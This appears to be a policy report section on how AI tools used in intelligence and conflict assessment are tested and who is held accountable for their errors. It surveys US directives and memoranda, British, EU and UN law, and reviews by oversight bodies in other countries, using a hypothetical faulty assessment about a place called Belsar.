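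The Pentagon's more detailed documents differ in authority. According to CSIAC's slides, manuals set requirements and guidebooks add detail. A manual from the Department of Defense (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing, which examines AI systems under realistic conditions of use. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers guidance on testing during development.

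The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, has published four test frameworks, which cover the model, its integration with other systems, its use by people, and its performance in operations (CDAO, 2024). Its toolkit for generative AI adds 33 tools and a guide to deciding whether the technology suits the task. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes the toolkit as a "technical resource", which suggests it is more an aid for project leaders than a test they must pass. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) more directly tells staff to test tools in a controlled environment and to allow for the same input producing different outputs.

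The January strategy works against some of this guidance. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among possible "blockers" to rapid deployment and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. It also bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Usage is a poor measure of accuracy, because analysts will also make heavy use of a tool they trust too much.

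Civilian guidance is less binding. In 2023 NIST, the American standards institute, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It calls for testing before deployment and regularly during operation, but each organisation decides how much risk to accept. Albrecht proposes that the UN test predictive models in a controlled setting, such as DPPA or the UN Futures Lab, before approving them for wider use. This would give field staff some assurance, but the proposal is one researcher's recommendation, not UN policy.

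### Who could run independent tests

An independent tester needs access to realistic, often secret, data and must not depend on the tool's supplier or the office using it. Few organisations meet both conditions. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, is separate from the programmes it examines and, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), provides "independent evaluations of warfighting systems". That mission does not clearly include testing a chatbot that drafts political assessments.

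The National Security Agency (NSA) can handle secret material, and the White House memorandum gives its director a part in writing the standard test methods. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is taking a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models, though its deputy director did not name the companies involved. But the NSA is an intelligence agency, so it would be judging tools that the intelligence community wants to use.

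NIST is further removed from the intelligence agencies. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform will grade models on data that only NIST provides. That should limit leakage, but the platform covers only selected areas and would help here only if one of them resembled conflict assessment. The White House memorandum also includes plans for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it.

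Contractors can also write tests. In 2024 the Pentagon hired Scale AI, which later worked with CSIS on the escalation benchmark, to create evaluation sets for military uses of LLMs. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that, under the plan, Pentagon insiders would help write test questions that the models would not see beforehand. Such a company has the expertise but also a commercial interest in further government work.

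In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists urges the Pentagon to make benchmarking a formal part of its testing. The CDAO, an obvious office to approach about this, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's website now lists only two leaders and that spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven. Outsiders with a proposal or a complaint may therefore struggle to find the right official.

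University researchers cannot see an agency's files, but they can test the same commercial model on ACLED or UCDP data. Such a test may expose a weakness in the model, but it cannot show how well the agency's search component finds secret reports. To measure that, the agency could ask outside experts with security clearances to write a hidden test. It could then publish only the numbers of events, detections and false alarms.

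An agency can prove that it did not alter its forecasts later by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of forecasts, on the day they are made. When the agency declassifies the file years later, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the forecasts are unchanged. The file would have to contain every forecast the tool made in the period it covers, so that the agency could not release only its successes.

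## Who is accountable in the United States

Suppose an American intelligence agency had written the half-page on Belsar, a policymaker had acted on it, and the "third attack" had turned out to be false. Anyone who wanted an explanation would start with the analyst and could then go to the head of the agency, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), an inspector general and the intelligence committees of Congress. American rules on AI give most of them some duty. But the most detailed rules came from a 2024 White House framework that President Trump has since withdrawn. The directive that governs AI in the intelligence agencies still relies on that framework.

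### The analyst and the agency

Intelligence Community Directive 505 covers AI that American intelligence agencies develop, buy or use. Avril Haines signed it as DNI on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, and ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect his first executive orders. Under the directive, staff "remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI. The analyst who left the "third attack" in the draft therefore cannot blame the model. McMahon had wanted a rule like this in the analytic standards, but ODNI put it in the AI directive. Staff must also be able to challenge and reject a system's recommendations.

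That is fair for a sentence the analyst could have checked in a few minutes, but less fair for the 9 per cent forecast, which came from a contractor's model. For such cases, the directive requires each agency to have a process, run through its chief AI officer, for "identifying accountability" when a system's output is inaccurate. It does not specify who is accountable. An agency could choose the contractor, the data team or the official who approved the model, and it might not decide until something had gone wrong.

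Agencies must also be able to audit their AI systems and must do so periodically, though the directive sets no interval and does not require an outside auditor. They must enter every model in a central registry that other agencies can search. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, whom the DNI designates, decides what an entry contains. An entry with only the model's name would not help much at Belsar, where an investigator would need to know which version produced the forecast and how that version had performed in tests.

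The same officer is the "accountable official" for carrying out the directive. This responsibility covers the registry, which nobody has set up, but does not extend to wrong assessments. The directive sets no penalties, so any consequences for a careless analyst or manager would have to come from ordinary personnel rules.

### Telling the reader about AI

Directive 505 requires agencies to inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. An agency may omit the notice if operations, security, or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. The directive does not require agencies to record how often they use these exceptions, so an inspector who suspected overuse would have no such record to check.

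The directive also does not define "substantially influenced". A model might have translated the rebels' Telegram post, ranked the incoming reports or written the whole draft. If all of these count, almost every assessment will soon carry the mark and readers will stop noticing it. If only drafting counts, a policymaker will not learn that software selected which reports the analyst read. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's template is more useful than a single mark because it shows which steps a machine performed.

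Most of the directive does not apply to AI that is free to the public, provided the agency uses it lawfully, without modifying it, and on the same terms as the public. An analyst who researches Belsar with a free chatbot has no duty under Directive 505 to mark the result, although the separate rules on citing sources still apply. The exemption does not apply if the agency pays for an account with the same chatbot. This distinction is odd, since an agency probably has less control over a free service than over one it has a contract for.

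The exemption for a department's own tools makes more sense. An intelligence agency inside the Pentagon doesn't have to follow the directive when its staff use a Pentagon chatbot for a travel memo, but it does when they use the chatbot for intelligence. The directive may not have covered the report about the Chinese ship, because the directive binds the intelligence agencies and the analyst worked at a special operations command.

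### Reports written by AI alone

The US accountability framework dates from 24 October 2024, when President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25; Executive Office of the President, 2024). The memorandum told defence and intelligence agencies to revise their policies to account for inaccurate outputs and "threats to analytic integrity". It warned that training might not prevent automation bias and that existing procedures might not deal with intentional or negligent misuse. It also ordered a companion document with detailed rules, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2024).

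The framework prohibited agencies from producing and disseminating reports based solely on AI output "without sufficient warnings" that would let the reader recognise them as such. An agency could therefore let a model write an assessment unaided, as long as it gave readers sufficient warning. A separate provision presumed that AI was "high-impact" when it was the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis. High-impact uses had to meet a list of minimum practices.

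Both provisions depended on the word "sole" or "solely", which the framework did not define. If an analyst had corrected one date in the Belsar draft, the agency could have argued that the text no longer rested solely on AI. Under a broader test that was harder to avoid, AI was also high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety or national security. An edited draft could meet that test if it led a policymaker to leave aid workers in a dangerous town.

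Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess in writing the system's purpose, likely benefits and possible failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have it evaluated by people who had not helped develop it. It also had to train the operators, take steps against automation bias and establish who was accountable for decisions based on the output. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following these practices.

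The CIA produced its first AI-generated report while the framework was in force. If AI wrote the report alone and the CIA disseminated it, the agency was required to warn readers. The public accounts do not mention a warning.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for up to a year at a time, after explaining in writing why following it would increase certain risks or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The framework also called for an unclassified count of waivers every year. Directive 505 separately requires agencies to report waivers to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days.

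These waivers covered only the minimum practices. Nobody could waive the framework's prohibitions, including the one on unmarked reports. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the October version of the Department of Homeland Security's own policy now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, even a ban on a particular use, and that experts are alarmed. The department has an intelligence office, so this matters for analysis too, although Directive 505 would still bind that office.

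### What NSPM-11 put in its place

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, "rescinds and replaces" an earlier memorandum, NSM-25. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made agencies dependent on single suppliers.

The new memorandum has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available without delay. "Adaptation" means using commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers. "Assurance" requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to undergo the testing described in the previous section. Under "accountability", agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and must respect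 Americans' civil liberties and privacy.

Commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations" at every level of command. These are the obligations of the accountability pillar, which do not include the accuracy of an assessment. A false claim about a rebel attack abroad, for example, would not breach them, because it does not censor or surveil any American or deprive one of a right. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) also treats the clause as being about Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

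Accuracy falls under "assurance", and NSPM-11 places that duty on the "national security enterprise", meaning all the agencies together. The memorandum names no one in particular, so an official could not use it to identify who must explain a wrong AI forecast. This probably matters less in practice than on paper, because agency heads already answered for their agencies' work and the memorandum does not affect their legal authority. The memorandum also creates no enforceable rights, so no one can use it to sue the government.

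NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the warning on AI-only reports, the high-impact category or the minimum practices. It leaves the details to later documents, several of which are relevant to assessments.

| Due in 2026 | Document | Who must produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
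| 3 September | Classified annex | Not named |
| 3 October | Strategy for managing AI risk, with basic security practices | DNI, Secretary of War, NSA director |
| 3 October | Standard test methods | DNI and Secretary of War, through the NSA director |
| 3 October | Training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do | DNI and Secretary of War |

By early December none of these appeared to be public. Officials may still have met the deadlines, since the annex is classified and the White House has to review the strategy before publication.

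The governance policy matters most for accountability because it could restore rules on warnings, waivers and human oversight. It is supposed to follow the government's civilian AI rules as far as appropriate. NSM-25 required its framework to be public where feasible, but NSPM-11 does not require this of the policy that will replace it, so officials may already be following rules that outsiders cannot read.

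### A directive that relies on withdrawn rules

Directive 505 required the intelligence community's chief AI officer to establish a risk management framework for all the agencies. The framework had to include at least the use restrictions and minimum practices in NSM-25 and the 2024 framework. NSPM-11 then rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The 2024 framework must be part of that guidance, since NSM-25 required it. The status of Directive 505 is much less clear.

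The whole directive is unlikely to have lapsed too, even though one of its stated aims was to advance NSM-25. Its cited authorities are the National Security Act, a 2022 statute and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, and none of these depends on NSM-25. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to update their existing policies, which would make little sense if it had abolished them.

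More likely, the directive still stands and only the rules it borrowed are in doubt. ODNI could argue that the directive adopted the practices as they stood when Haines signed it, which made them ODNI's own rules. An agency that wanted to move faster could reply that no one has to follow practices from a document that is no longer in effect. The wording supports either argument. ODNI's case would be stronger if the chief AI officer had written the practices into a separate framework before June 2026, but the directive shows only that the officer was supposed to.

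| Rule | Origin | Position since 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff answer for analysis made with AI | Directive 505 | Probably in force |
| Readers learn of substantial AI influence, unless security or similar reasons prevent it | Directive 505 | Probably in force |
| AI-only reports always carry a warning | 2024 framework | In doubt |
| Realistic tests, evaluation by outsiders to the project, steps against automation bias | 2024 framework | In doubt |
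| Agencies report waivers to the community's chief AI officer within three days | Directive 505 | Probably in force, but there may be no practices left to waive |
| Chief AI officers report waivers to the national security adviser within three days | 2024 framework | Probably ended |
| Yearly public count of waivers | 2024 framework | Probably ended |

The difference would matter if a model produced the Belsar assessment with no human involvement and the agency wanted to hide this because revealing the tool would expose a method. Directive 505 would let the agency omit the notice, but the framework would not have, because its rule on AI-only reports had no exception for secrecy. An agency could still have protected the method by withholding the report or having an analyst work on it.

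In July 2026, a month after the framework was rescinded, the intelligence community's public page *AI Ethics* still listed it. By 21 November the page had been renamed *SI Ethics* and listed an "SI Framework", with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". The new name follows Trump's change of terminology. *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the change to that department's emails, speeches, websites and job titles. Someone evidently edited the intelligence page without removing the withdrawn framework. The edit is poor evidence that the framework is still in force, but an analyst who consulted the page could reasonably conclude that it is.

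ODNI does not appear to have published a revised Directive 505. The revision is not clearly late, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their policies after the new guidance comes out and sets no deadline. ODNI could act sooner, however, because the directive lets the chief AI officer add restrictions and practices to the community's risk framework. That officer could restate the warning rule without waiting for the White House.

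The DNI, Jay Clayton, is in a good position to get the missing rules finished because he also runs the White House's AI portfolio, which he took over on 5 October, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. He chairs the administration's AI task force, which is looking at how existing law can make AI companies behave responsibly, and Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports mostly positive reviews of his work there. But he now supervises the agencies' use of AI while helping to set national policy towards the companies that supply it, which gives Congress more reason to examine how he handles a supplier's failure.

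### What the law still requires

A president can replace a predecessor's memorandum in a day but cannot repeal a statute. The main statute here is 50 U.S.C. § 3334m, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. It requires the DNI to establish policies on how the intelligence agencies buy, develop and use AI, and to "review or revise" them every year. A review that changes nothing would meet that requirement, so the statute alone does not require the DNI to fix Directive 505.

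The policies must set minimum guidelines for judging a model's performance. These include when to retrain or retire a model, what documents an auditor should receive, and how to enforce performance targets in contracts with outside suppliers. For example, a contract for the Belsar forecasting model could require it to beat a simple baseline on new events. If the model failed to do so, the agency could enforce the contract against the supplier instead of leaving the analyst to defend the forecast.

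Congress strengthened the section in the defence act of 18 December 2025, which also contained that year's intelligence authorisation. The DNI must now apply the policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer the DNI chooses, must set standards for testing models in proportion to risk. Congress lists machine translation, object detection and object recognition as common uses. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention forecasting or drafting assessments.

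The same act requires every agency head to track and evaluate the performance of the agency's AI, including its "efficacy" and "trustworthiness". This requirement comes closer than anything in NSPM-11 to making a named official accountable for accuracy. An agency head who had never measured how often a drafting tool invented facts would struggle to show compliance. But the act sets no error rate or penalty, and it does not require any notice to readers.

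The act does not authorise intelligence officers to make a supplier alter a model to favour a viewpoint. It also directed the DNI to write standards within 60 days for removing the application of the Chinese company DeepSeek from the agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security. The community's chief information officer must supply model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary technology. These terms could make it easier for an agency to replace a model that it has found to perform poorly.

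### Personal information inside a model

Other rules cover privacy. In late 2024, lawyers from several agencies issued interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs. The guidance (Intelligence Community, 2024) requires agencies to acquire these models lawfully, protect information about Americans and carry out regular reviews. It applies existing rules under Executive Order 12333, which limit what the agencies may collect and keep about Americans.

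Those rules suit databases better than LLMs. An official can find an American aid worker's entry in a database, check whether the agency may keep it, and delete it if not. Feldman (2026) points out in *The Collection Fallacy* that a model encodes features of its training data as patterns rather than storing the data as entries. Feldman calls the interim guidance an important first step towards closing this gap.

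Much depends on whether an agency has "acquired" a model. According to a summary, *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, an agency acquires a model when it hosts the model or gains access to it in a way that is not available to the public. That would include a copy on a classified network but not a chatbot that an analyst uses on the same terms as the public. The guidance also covers changes to a model, prompts and outputs.

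The guidance would matter at Belsar if the analyst asked about an American among the aid workers, but it does not help decide who is accountable for the false attack. Its status is also uncertain. The intelligence community's website still described the guidance as interim two years after its release. NSM-25 had told agencies to address models trained on personal information, so the guidance may be part of what NSPM-11 rescinded. The underlying rules under Executive Order 12333 apply either way.

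### Inspectors general and Congress

Inspectors general investigate and audit agencies from within the government, and can examine the logs and drafts behind a secret assessment. Directive 505 requires agencies to have procedures for reporting the misuse of AI to the appropriate oversight offices, anonymously where appropriate. An analyst would have grounds to complain if a manager removed an AI notice to avoid embarrassment and had no security reason for doing so.

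Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the House intelligence committee's authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the intelligence community's inspector general new powers and establish a chief AI officer for the community. Directive 505, which a DNI can rewrite, already provides for such an officer. Putting the post in law would mean that only Congress could change it. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would also greatly increase spending on access to the most advanced models for collection and cyber operations, so there would be more to oversee.

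The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its own version of the annual intelligence bill in May by 14 votes to 3 (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026). According to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, this version contains his measures on transparency and accountability in the agencies' use of AI, including in decisions that could lead to deaths. Neither version appeared to have become law by early December. Congress could use the final act to require a warning on AI-only reports, so that a later presidential memorandum could not remove the requirement.

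The committees can also give instructions without writing them into the statute. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2026 says that the executive branch "shall comply with" all directions in the committee's report. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has a classified annex with the budget decisions, which any senator may read under the chamber's rules but the public may not. Voters therefore cannot see how much Congress allows an agency to spend on AI or compare that amount with spending on testing.

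If a committee investigated the Belsar forecast, it would probably want to question the contractor that built the model, but a new order may make this harder. On 20 November 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch. Crowell & Moring report that contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, and that the order extends to subcontractors. If the contractor had warned the agency by email that the model performed badly in quiet districts, the administration could claim privilege over the email. The committee might then have to rely on the agency's own account of what it knew.

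## Oversight in Britain, Europe and the United Nations

British law controls how intelligence agencies obtain information much more closely than what they conclude from it. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, GCHQ would need a warrant from a minister, approved by a judicial commissioner, to intercept a Northern Front commander's phone. If an analyst then gave the transcript to an LLM and the draft included a third attack that the transcript didn't mention, the mistake would not in itself breach the Act.

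The Act also covers bulk personal datasets, collections in which most of the people are of no intelligence interest. In the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2023) endorsed a lighter regime, subject to conditions, for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Parliament created one in 2024. A store of public posts from around Belsar could contain thousands of names. These rules may therefore determine whether an agency can keep the store and let a model search it, but they do not require the search to find the right report.

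### Britain's commissioner and parliamentary committee

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees the use of these powers by more than 600 public authorities, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). The commissioner's office, IPCO (2025), says its main interests in AI are whether it lets authorities investigate more people and how it changes the intrusion into their privacy. If a model wrongly identified a Belsar trader as a rebel courier and an agency sought a warrant on that basis, the commissioner would have good reason to examine the model. If the same model added a nonexistent attack to a ministerial briefing, the error would probably fall outside those interests.

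The commissioner's technical advisers, IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, take a wider view in their *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025). The aid asks why the past should be a good guide to the future, what effects false positives and false negatives would have, who decides how often to retest a model, how staff report harm that follows from its results, and whether one model's output feeds another without anyone checking it. These questions would suit the Belsar forecasting model well. But the aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, and the panel's advice cannot bind the judicial commissioners.

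The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament comes closer to examining the content of assessments. Its nine members, drawn from both Houses, routinely see highly classified material. Its remit includes the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers, so the committee could ask who had checked a faulty draft and how often the drafting tool made such mistakes. The Foreign Affairs Committee would be responsible for scrutinising a paper by the Foreign Office's own desk officers, but it has no such routine access to secret material.

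The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament chooses its own subjects, and in March 2026 it had no inquiry into AI. It was examining cloud technologies, which the agencies need to run large models, and the loss of data about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. In December 2025 the committee complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit, although it welcomed the first signs of action.

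Two months later, a parliamentary question asked whether the government would let the committee summon witnesses and punish people from the agencies who misled it. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2013 law on the committee already aimed to give it the access it needed (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). Access to documents would not always be enough. In the West Midlands case, MPs learned about Copilot only after the chief constable had twice wrongly told them where the invented match came from.

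### The exemptions and Privacy International's case against them

Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers the intelligence agencies. It requires personal data to be accurate and restricts decisions about a person based solely on automated processing. Section 110 lifts many of these duties where national security requires it. The Equality Act 2010 likewise permits proportionate action to safeguard national security. In the half-page on Belsar, a sentence naming the Front's district commander would be personal data, but most of the text would not.

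Privacy International argues that exemptions from data protection, human rights and equality law remove safeguards that AI makes more necessary. It also argues that the Investigatory Powers Act has serious gaps because it predates the present technology. The group wants some existing safeguards strengthened and certain uses clearly prohibited, especially automated decision-making. In a companion essay, it concludes that British agencies are using AI with "few guardrails or consequences".

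The argument is strongest on privacy. An exemption that made sense when an official could read only a few files has a much larger effect when a model can profile everyone in a dataset. However, "exempted" overstates the intelligence agencies' position under human rights law. The Human Rights Act has no general exception for them, but allows them to interfere with privacy when this is necessary and proportionate. A ban on automated decisions would also have little effect in a case like Belsar, where an analyst approved the draft and a minister acted on it.

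The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the group by early December. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already made a related criticism of AI law in general. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law "patchy and confused" and points out that no single body coordinates regulation. It credits the government with steps to reduce some risks, particularly to national security. It also objects that technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations may know less about the risks. A ministry that bought the Belsar forecasting model could be in that position.

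### Is an early-warning tool covered by the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also excludes from the Act AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation uses them.

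Suppose the foreign ministry monitoring Belsar belongs to an EU member state. The exclusion depends on what the tool is for, so the ministry's civilian status does not settle whether the Act applies. The ministry uses the tool to decide whether to withdraw aid workers, send a mediator or move money. These decisions mainly concern diplomacy and aid, even if the defence ministry also reads the forecasts. The tool therefore does not serve national security exclusively, and the Act probably applies.

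*Recital 24*, the official explanation of the exclusion, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading. Under the recital, the Act covers a system with both an excluded and a non-excluded purpose, as well as a military system later used, even temporarily, for civilian or humanitarian ends.

The ministry's lawyers could reply that warning of foreign wars is a national security task, and the Act does not define national security. When the Act was still a draft, the civil society group ECNL (2022) asked whether the military exclusion would cover peacekeeping and conflict prevention, which the EU treaties list among the tasks of the common defence policy. The final wording does not rule out that argument. An EU military mission that used the tool only to protect its troops would have a much stronger claim to the exclusion than a ministry's aid desk.

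Courts may later narrow the AI Act's exclusion for national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law. It also argues that national security will be hard to separate from public security, which the Act does not exclude.

Being covered by the Act would change less for the ministry than it might expect. The Act's heaviest duties, on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing, migration and the courts, but not forecasts of armed conflict. The same software could change category if its use changed.

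| Use of the Belsar tool | Does the Act apply? | Is the use high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency uses it only to judge threats to the state | No | Not applicable |
| An army uses it only to protect its troops | No | Not applicable |
| The foreign ministry uses it for aid and mediation | Probably | No |
| The foreign and defence ministries share it | Probably | No |
| An immigration office uses it to help decide asylum claims from the district | Yes | Probably |

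According to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page by the compliance software company Modulos, the duties for listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027. That would give even the immigration office time to prepare.

The ministry would get some help from the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models, which require a company that sells an LLM in Europe to give documentation of its capabilities and limits to businesses and public bodies that build it into their own systems. The Act also requires disclosure when AI has generated a text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This rule does not cover a confidential note to a minister. If the ministry put the half-page on its website, the desk officer's review would probably remove the duty to disclose,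 even though the officer had missed the invented attack.

The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, parties need not apply it to activities related to protecting their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with applicable international law, including international human rights law. The convention does not cover matters of national defence.

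The convention's exemption for activities "related to" national security is broader than the AI Act's, which uses the word "exclusively". A ministry that could not plausibly claim that its early-warning tool served only national security could still argue that the tool was related to it, so the convention might not apply to a system that the Act covered. If the convention did apply, it would cover the system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A false report of a rebel attack would matter if it led to a violation of someone's rights, but a wrong forecast alone would not.

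### Reviews by oversight bodies in other countries

New Zealand has published one of the most direct official reviews of AI in intelligence work. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) summarises a classified inspection of the country's security service and its signals agency. Horsley, the inspector-general, examined how the agencies assess, approve and deploy AI systems, and reviewed their policies and internal controls. Both had approached AI cautiously. Neither had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them, and staff appeared to understand that a person must verify those outputs.

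Most of the problems Horsley found were in the records. Guidance on AI was spread across the agencies' document systems, and some documents did not describe the risks well enough. Horsley wants each tool to have one current source of information that is easy to find. The agencies were fixing some of the gaps, and their expert advisory group was still working on a risk framework for AI.

The finding that neither agency relied on AI for decisions is only partly reassuring, because both use AI for triage, which influences what analysts read. The unclassified summary gives no error rates. The review covered only these two agencies, which mainly collect intelligence and protect security. It left out the National Assessments Bureau, which writes assessments for New Zealand's government.

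Australia's earlier review did include such a body, the Office of National Intelligence, which prepares assessments for the prime minister. *Preliminary Inquiry* (Jessup, 2024) covered this office and five other agencies. Jessup, then inspector-general, sent them written questions between January and April 2024 and followed up where necessary. He found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights, and no AI that acted or decided on its own, but he named automation bias and biased data as risks. He made three recommendations, that the agencies keep improving their governance, make systems more transparent and auditable, and keep talking to policymakers about AI law.

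Jessup's inquiry is weak evidence about current practice. It relied heavily on the agencies' own answers, reported no independent tests, and predates LLMs that can do much of the work they now do. A follow-up would also need technical skill. The inspector-general's office had not begun using AI in its core work by May 2026, according to IGIS's *AI Transparency Statement 2026* (2026), and its access to AI depends on the platforms its department supplies. The agencies it oversees do not have to publish such a statement. Information Age's *Govt agencies ramp up AI but no policies in place* reports that Australia's rules on public disclosure and accountable officials for AI exempt defence and the "national security community".

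Norwegian law explicitly limits this kind of oversight. The EOS Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence services, checks that they obey the law, respect individual rights and do not unduly harm society, but it may not review how effective they are. The committee writes in its *Annual report for 2025* (2026) that it paid particular attention to AI during its inspections of the foreign intelligence service, including four at headquarters. The report's chapter on the service contains no finding about AI. The inspectors may have found nothing wrong, or nothing they could publish. Even if they had discovered that an LLM's assessments were often false, the committee could not have criticised the service simply for poor analysis.

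The Norwegian committee found two faults in a surveillance system. The service had unlawfully stored email subject lines in bulk, using purchased software that the supplier had not tailored to the service's needs. In a separate case, staff testing the system mistakenly ran a collection on real data instead of test data. The committee did not consider the second error serious, because the only target was an email address the service had set up itself. An agency that buys an LLM faces similar risks when it connects the model to secret files or tests it on them.

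Canada's review may reach further into the foreign ministry than the others. In *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (Deschamps, 2025), the head of the country's intelligence review agency notified the prime minister and twelve other ministers, including the foreign minister, that the agency is examining how departments define, use and govern AI in their national security and intelligence work. The agency can see all the departments' information except cabinet confidences, and may inspect technical systems itself. It does not appear to have published findings yet. The review is timely because Canada's security service planned to try AI for transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026).

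The recent Dutch dispute concerns data more than models. The oversight committee, the CTIVD, found that the civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, had not handled personal data with enough care, according to parliamentary questions published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette. In their response, AIVD and MIVD (2026) defend bulk datasets as a way to find patterns in foreign shipping on the North Sea and understand its intentions. This work is close to conflict assessment, and a model could do some of it. The committee's finding about data handling leaves open whether the services judged the ships' intentions correctly.

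### Who answers for a United Nations assessment?

Suppose the UN's political affairs department, DPPA, had written the half-page, and an aid agency had moved its staff into a town that the text wrongly called safe. The families of anyone killed there could not normally sue the UN, because a 1946 convention gives it immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it waives that immunity in a particular case.

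The convention also requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes, but courts have not made immunity depend on this. In 2016 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case brought by Haitians over the cholera that UN peacekeepers had carried into their country. The claimants argued that the UN had offered them no other remedy, but the court held that the UN was still immune. Families suing over a faulty assessment would have an even harder case, since they would also have to show that it had caused their relatives' deaths.

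Accountability is therefore internal. The officer who wrote the assessment answers to the head of the department, who answers to the Secretary-General, who answers to the member states. In 2022 the heads of UN organisations endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI. The principles call for structures that assign responsibility for AI-based decisions to people or legal entities, and for investigations when AI causes harm. They do not give the people harmed access to a court or a right to compensation.

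The Office of Internal Oversight Services can audit, evaluate and investigate DPPA, and the external Board of Auditors can examine its finances and management. Either could check whether DPPA had tested a drafting tool, kept the prompts and trained the staff who used it. They are less suited to judging whether DPPA understood the Northern Front correctly, and the government fighting the Front may sit on the committees that receive their reports.

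The UN has sometimes ordered a special inquiry into a major failure. In 2012, more than three years after Sri Lanka's civil war ended, an internal review criticised the UN's conduct during the war's last months, including officials' reluctance to publish casualty figures. Such a review can examine political judgements that an ordinary audit would not, but the UN is unlikely to order one for something as small as half a page about Belsar.

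DPPA's Innovation Cell tries to prevent harm earlier. According to UNSSC, the Cell treats an AI system as a set of layers (data, infrastructure, computing power, model design and final application) and applies "do no harm", an established rule of peacebuilding, to each.

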